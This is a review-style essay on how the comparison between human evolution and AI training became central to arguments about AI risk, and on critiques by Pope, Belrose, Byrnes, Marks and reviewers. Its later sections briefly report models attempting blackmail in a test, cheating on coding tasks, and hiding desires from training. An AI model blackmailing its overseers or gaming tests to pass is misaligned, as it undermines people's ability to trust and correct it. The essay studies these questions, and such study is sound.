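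The smallpox example supports him, since the campaign served motives that people had always had. But those motives were the people's own, and the AI's makers are in the position of the selecting process. By that process's standard, a man who never considers donating sperm is a worse result than a doctor who eradicates a disease. The squiggle example also shows why the weak version can be enough for disaster without any change in values, if the AI has such a drive and becomes able to act on it freely. The weak version does not establish either condition. In 2023 the commenter doubted that existing models had drives abstract enough to behave this way, and human evolution cannot answer that question about networks.

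## Why did the analogy become central, and how far has it lost ground?

One historical case supports only modest conclusions, yet by 2022 human evolution was the standard precedent in Yudkowsky's and Soares's writing on AI risk. Nobody seems to have studied how this happened. Some of the people involved have stated their reasons, but the rest of the explanation has to be inferred.

### Why writers on AI risk relied on it

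Proponents most often said they used the analogy because they had no other case. Yudkowsky and Soares both said so in 2022, as does the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*. This reason better explains why a few writers chose the example than why their readers accepted it. It also assumes that training should be compared to evolution rather than to a lifetime of learning, of which there are billions of cases.

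A shortage of capable AI systems probably also helped the analogy at first. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave no concrete examples of mesa-optimization because they expected it mainly in more advanced systems. A forum writer who urged people to drop the analogy in 2026 grants that such broad comparisons may have been a reasonable part of anyone's best guess in 2005. The writer also recalls expecting in 2015 that any AI capable of remotely intelligent behaviour would have easily observable goals, because intelligent behaviour and such goals always seem to go together in animals.

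But the shortage of models to study doesn't explain why the analogy was most prominent in 2022. By then GPT-3 was two years old, and Langosco and colleagues had already trained the agents that ran past the coin. Soares put little weight on models' good behaviour, so for him the arrival of language models did little to fill the gap in the evidence. This reason is also on record, and it explains the timing better than the shortage does.

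The analogy may have caught on because readers already knew Yudkowsky's 2007 essays, though this is an inference. The essays had taught them to separate what selection favoured from what an animal wants, and they then had only to apply that distinction to AI. Wei Dai had already done so in a 2003 mailing list message that went mostly unnoticed. That fits this explanation, but it could also reflect who happened to read the list.

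Yudkowsky's own position may have mattered as much. He created LessWrong, the forum where he posted *AGI Ruin*. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the American magazine Reason, the overlap between that forum's readers and the effective altruism movement made his ideas on AI safety highly influential among technology philanthropists. This claim is about his ideas as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about the evolution analogy.

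The analogy's brevity plausibly also helped it become central, though nobody has measured how much. Soares put it in a single sentence about apes and the humans they became, and few arguments about training methods are that short. Several people have defended analogies on similar grounds, saying that most audiences need something concrete. One commenter in 2026 blamed grammar, arguing that human languages assume somebody is acting, so it is cumbersome to describe natural selection without speaking as though it wanted something.

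Short statements of the analogy sometimes blurred the difference between evolution and gradient descent. A forum summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* describes evolution as Yudkowsky's "primary example of using gradient descent to align a system". Evolution did not use gradient descent, and Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the two processes are alike enough for the analogy to hold.

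### A prize for the case against

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from AI, invited essays that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Pope's essay on the sharp left turn won one of two $50,000 first prizes from a field of 135 entries, as Schukraft (2023) reported on 29 September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The other first prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years.

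The prize is the clearest sign of official recognition that any critic of the analogy has received. It shows that the judges found Pope's argument useful, but the announcement doesn't show how many of them believed it. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that they sometimes liked an entry for arguing crisply for a conclusion they rejected. He could easily imagine a different panel choosing different winners. The foundation was also looking for challenges to its own views. One of the second prizes went to the essay *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, and a separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for what the foundation considered the best recent challenge to its outlook on AI.

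The prize brought the essay more readers and more criticism. The critic who disputed Pope's account of how culture began replied because the award had made the essay so visible.

### "AI is easy to control"

Late in 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, launched the website AI Optimists with an essay, *AI is easy to control*. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, replied on 1 December with *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. According to his reply, Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, "a tail risk worth considering".

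Belrose and Pope's case relies little on evolution. In a line quoted in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, they deny that humans are "aligned to evolution" and refer readers to Pope's earlier essay for a debunking of the analogy. They rely instead on a comparison with a person's innate reward circuits. Evolution had to shape people through those circuits, they argue, whereas developers act as the reward system themselves, because gradient descent changes a network's weights directly. They call this "white box" control, as opposed to influencing a system only from outside with rewards, punishments and instructions.

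Soares replied within days in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, after skimming the essay. To answer the claim that present methods already work, he imagined someone who trains squirrels to reproduce well, sees them doing so, and doubts that they would invent birth control if they could. Nobody should expect squirrels to invent birth control, he argued, so their failure to do so is not substantial evidence about what cleverer squirrels would do.

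Pope replied that Soares had misread "white box" in the essay as a claim that people understand what a system's weights do, when the term referred to how well an optimizer can control a system whose weights it can adjust. On the squirrels, Pope said without qualification that evolution analogies are bad, and he thought drawing inferences about machine learning from evolution was "only slightly less absurd" than drawing conclusions about cheesy jokes from cheese.

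The squirrel example is a good reply to anyone who takes a weak system's good behaviour as proof that a strong one will be safe. But it gives a reason to expect the strong one to misbehave only if the AI, like the squirrel, has drives that just happen to match the training objective, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

The main disagreement between the two sides does not depend on examples from animals. Pope thinks human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so an AI would be aligned well before it could destroy civilization. Soares thinks an AI will easily work out what people want but will not care, because it can copy a person's thinking well without acquiring that person's motives. His best illustration is a thought experiment in which developers train an AI on a vast record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it reasons as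 he did. The AI then uses that reasoning to notice that it is not human, ask what its own motives are, and compare them with those of the strange beings who built it.

Byrnes also made an argument that did not rely on natural selection. He pointed out that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain won't necessarily overwrite it. The reassuring argument that training removes hidden aims therefore may not hold for an AI that learns as brains do. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite secret desires, and said developers have far more control over an AI anyway. They can cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language, or return it to an earlier state.

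The AI researcher Sam Marks shares much of the worry about misaligned AI, which makes his view of the analogy especially useful evidence of its standing. In a comment under Byrnes's reply, he agreed with Belrose and Pope that evolution is misleading about many aspects of alignment. Gradient descent, for example, makes it harder for a system to preserve habits of thought that don't help its score. He was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people. He worried about much smarter systems that behave well in a laboratory and then act in the world, where people can monitor little of what they do.

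Marks imagines a model that knows about the "thumbs-up" button its trainers press. Throughout its training, button presses and happy humans have always occurred together. He thinks it isn't obvious which of the two the model will come to value, since both are simple concepts to a system that knows a lot about the world. This is the same problem as in the maze with the red doors, but in the setting where developers now work. Marks's argument would be just as strong without evolution.

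### The case against analogies in general

In 2024 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum extended the criticism to most analogies about AI risk. The essay collected ten of them from well-known people, including Soares's sentence about apes, a comparison with octopuses and one with nuclear weapons. The writer complained that people offer such comparisons as illustrations, but audiences take them as models of how AI works.

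People also choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still maul its owner as an adult. The writer asked why a golden retriever would not have served equally well. Either comparison can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. The writer thought that arguing from evolution that inner misalignment is likely would require searching for all relevant examples, including those that turned out well, and counting how often things went wrong.

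One reader objected that ignoring evolution altogether would discard "a major source of evidence we have about how intelligence was produced". Another noted that Belrose and Pope make their own comparison, between aligning an AI and raising a human, and hardly defend it. A third pointed out that nobody objects when physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, because what matters is whether the comparison supports the particular point somebody is making.

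The writer had also complained that readers of LessWrong attack comparisons with domestic animals more readily than comparisons with aliens, though people have kept animals for millennia and have never met an alien. One commenter agreed but defended the asymmetry, arguing that a comparison with aliens mostly conveys that we don't know what they will do, while a comparison with something familiar tempts people to assume that familiar patterns will hold.

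The writer's own alternative then drew the same criticism. It described future AIs as born into our society and filling roles shaped like human ones, which one reader thought sounded like children. The writer replied that the passage was deliberately evocative and labelled as such, but the exchange still suggests that the advice is hard to follow.

### The return in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares still use the analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book for a general audience. In Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", they argue that nobody could have predicted ice cream from the selection of humans for reproduction, or a peacock's tail from the selection of peacocks, and that AI developers are in a similar position. They describe several points where prediction can fail. Training may reward something other than what developers intend, the AI may form motives that differ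 from what was rewarded, and it may satisfy those motives in unforeseen ways once it has more power.

By 2025 the objection that gradient descent is not natural selection was already familiar. *Resources for Chapter 4*, in the book's online supplement, lists the difference between the two among the questions that the chapter covers implicitly, and so does not discuss it further there. The closest thing to an answer elsewhere in the supplement is *Why does gradient descent matter?*, which focuses on the people running the process rather than the process itself. It argues that when developers demand a new ability, they get "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer", which no engineer chose or understands.

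This is a better argument than the comparison alone, because it would hold even if gradient descent resembled nothing in nature. But the chapter describes the optimizer as working "by trial and error", which fits mutation much better than gradient descent. The lack of understanding is real, but it doesn't follow that developers have as little influence over the outcome as natural selection had, since they choose the examples and can change them. One forum reader who searched the chapter's resources for an answer to the selective breeding objection said they found none.

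### What reviewers made of it

The fullest reply came from the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) grant that evolution and gradient descent both adjust parameters step by step according to an objective, but say the similarity basically stops there. Like Pope, they object that evolution could alter only the genome, not what a brain learns. They compare evolution to training a procedure that then trains a network, and think surprises in such a network are weak evidence about a network that people train directly.

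Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare training to a person's upbringing. If someone grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, you can reliably predict that this person will too. They conclude that you do get what you train for. The example is fair for moral opinions that a community shares and keeps reinforcing. It is less relevant to what a person does after gaining power over the community, which is the situation Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about.

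The more serious criticism is that no test could disprove the theory. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that training never covered and hardly ever catch one plotting against humanity, yet Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as almost no evidence about the systems' motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

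The charge has some force, since Soares conceded in 2022 that doubters would probably keep doubting until it was too late. The cookie argument is weaker than it seems, because people trust a colleague's baking from long experience of colleagues, almost none of whom poison anyone, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could overpower everyone.

The book's supplement does offer cases from real models, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail in a test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praising Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares say these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human. They are right about the word "alien", and human-like vices do fit better with a network that learned from human writing. But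 this makes little difference to the claim about goals, because a model that cheats for human-like reasons is still not doing what its trainers wanted.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal publication Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) also objects that the book "leans heavily" on natural selection, although no engineer was there to pause evolution, try clever test cases and make changes. He adds that evolution was not constrained by the need to sell a useful product or obey the European Union's AI Act. Still, he considers it far too early for sceptics to declare victory, and he regards even a small chance of extinction as arguably too high.

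Kraus also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AI systems that are safe to study and the first that could kill everyone, but do not make clear why. Kraus guesses that they have in mind how far human intelligence pulled ahead of the chimpanzee's. If so, this part of the book also relies on the human case, through the abilities claim, but they do not defend the comparison there.

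The reviewer for Reason never mentions natural selection. The reviewer attacks the book's definition of intelligence, which combines predicting the world with steering it, and argues that language models only predict, while the parts of an AI agent that plan and act are conventional software that people wrote and can read. That description was doubtful, because developers were already training these systems directly on long coding tasks. The reviewer also offers markets as a rival analogy, arguing that they predict and steer too, that nobody designed or fully understands them, and that they have produced prosperity. The absence of evolution from a hostile review of the whole book suggests that this reader, at least, did not think the book's case depended on it.

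Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, thinks evolution is a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of AI training, and for showing that training a system to do something doesn't guarantee it will do it in new situations. But he thinks it is a bad analogy for conveying how hard alignment is. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's book replied that MacAskill had summarized the chapter inaccurately and had not engaged with its version of the argument. If MacAskill is right, Yudkowsky and Soares could keep their example but would need another basis for their confidence about how hard alignment is.

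### Calls in 2026 to drop it

The forum writer who allowed for analogies in 2005 thinks their time has passed. Somebody who knows nothing about the next war might estimate its casualties from the average of past wars. Once a particular war is under discussion, almost any direct evidence about it outweighs the average, and continuing to discuss wars in general becomes absurd. Researchers can now test how a given training method carries over to new situations, and the writer argues that even poor evidence of this kind is much better than a comparison with apes.

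A friend told the writer to offer a better analogy, and the writer had none. Similarly, someone who learns that objects in space don't move like objects in air may ask what their motion is like instead, but it resembles nothing in daily life. The writer partly agrees with the conclusions people draw from evolution and wants better support for them. The critic who preferred to compare training with breeding dogs reaches nearly the same position.

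Commenters disagreed about how much this criticism matters. One wanted everyone to gather evidence and let go of old arguments. Another answered the objection that evolution has no goals by saying that gradient descent has none either. A third agreed with much of the criticism but thought it missed the real argument, which is that a good score does not show how a network achieves it and which does not involve evolution.

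### What can be shown about its standing

No one appears to have surveyed AI researchers about the evolution analogy, so any claim that it has lost ground is an interpretation of published arguments, mostly from a few forums whose readers know one another.

Votes on those forums are a poor substitute. The Alignment Forum records separately how much readers value a comment and whether they agree with it. Marks's comment, in which he conceded that evolution misleads, has 22 points and +14 for agreement. Belrose's answer to Byrnes has 18 points and −57 for agreement. Each number covers a long comment on many subjects, and Belrose's did not discuss evolution. The votes reflect loyalty as well as opinion. In the discussion under Soares's reply, one participant asked Belrose not to turn optimism about AI into a tribe, and another answered that the existing communities were already pessimistic and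 her label was a reaction to them.

Some people who remain worried about AI no longer defend the comparison, or never needed it. Marks and Byrnes take their examples from reward buttons and from what one person learns in a lifetime. It is harder to show that the criticism changed anyone's mind, since Byrnes published his doubts in 2021 and Fernandez published his in 2022, both before Pope's essay. The analogy is also still in use. Its best-known advocates put it at the centre of a chapter in 2025, and critics were still writing rebuttals a year later.

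The easiest change to document is in how people use the analogy. In 2022 Yudkowsky held that the human case alone refuted whole families of alignment proposals. In 2026 the commenter who restated the argument without evolution still called humans evidence for it, "maybe the central example", but said that an example is not itself an argument.
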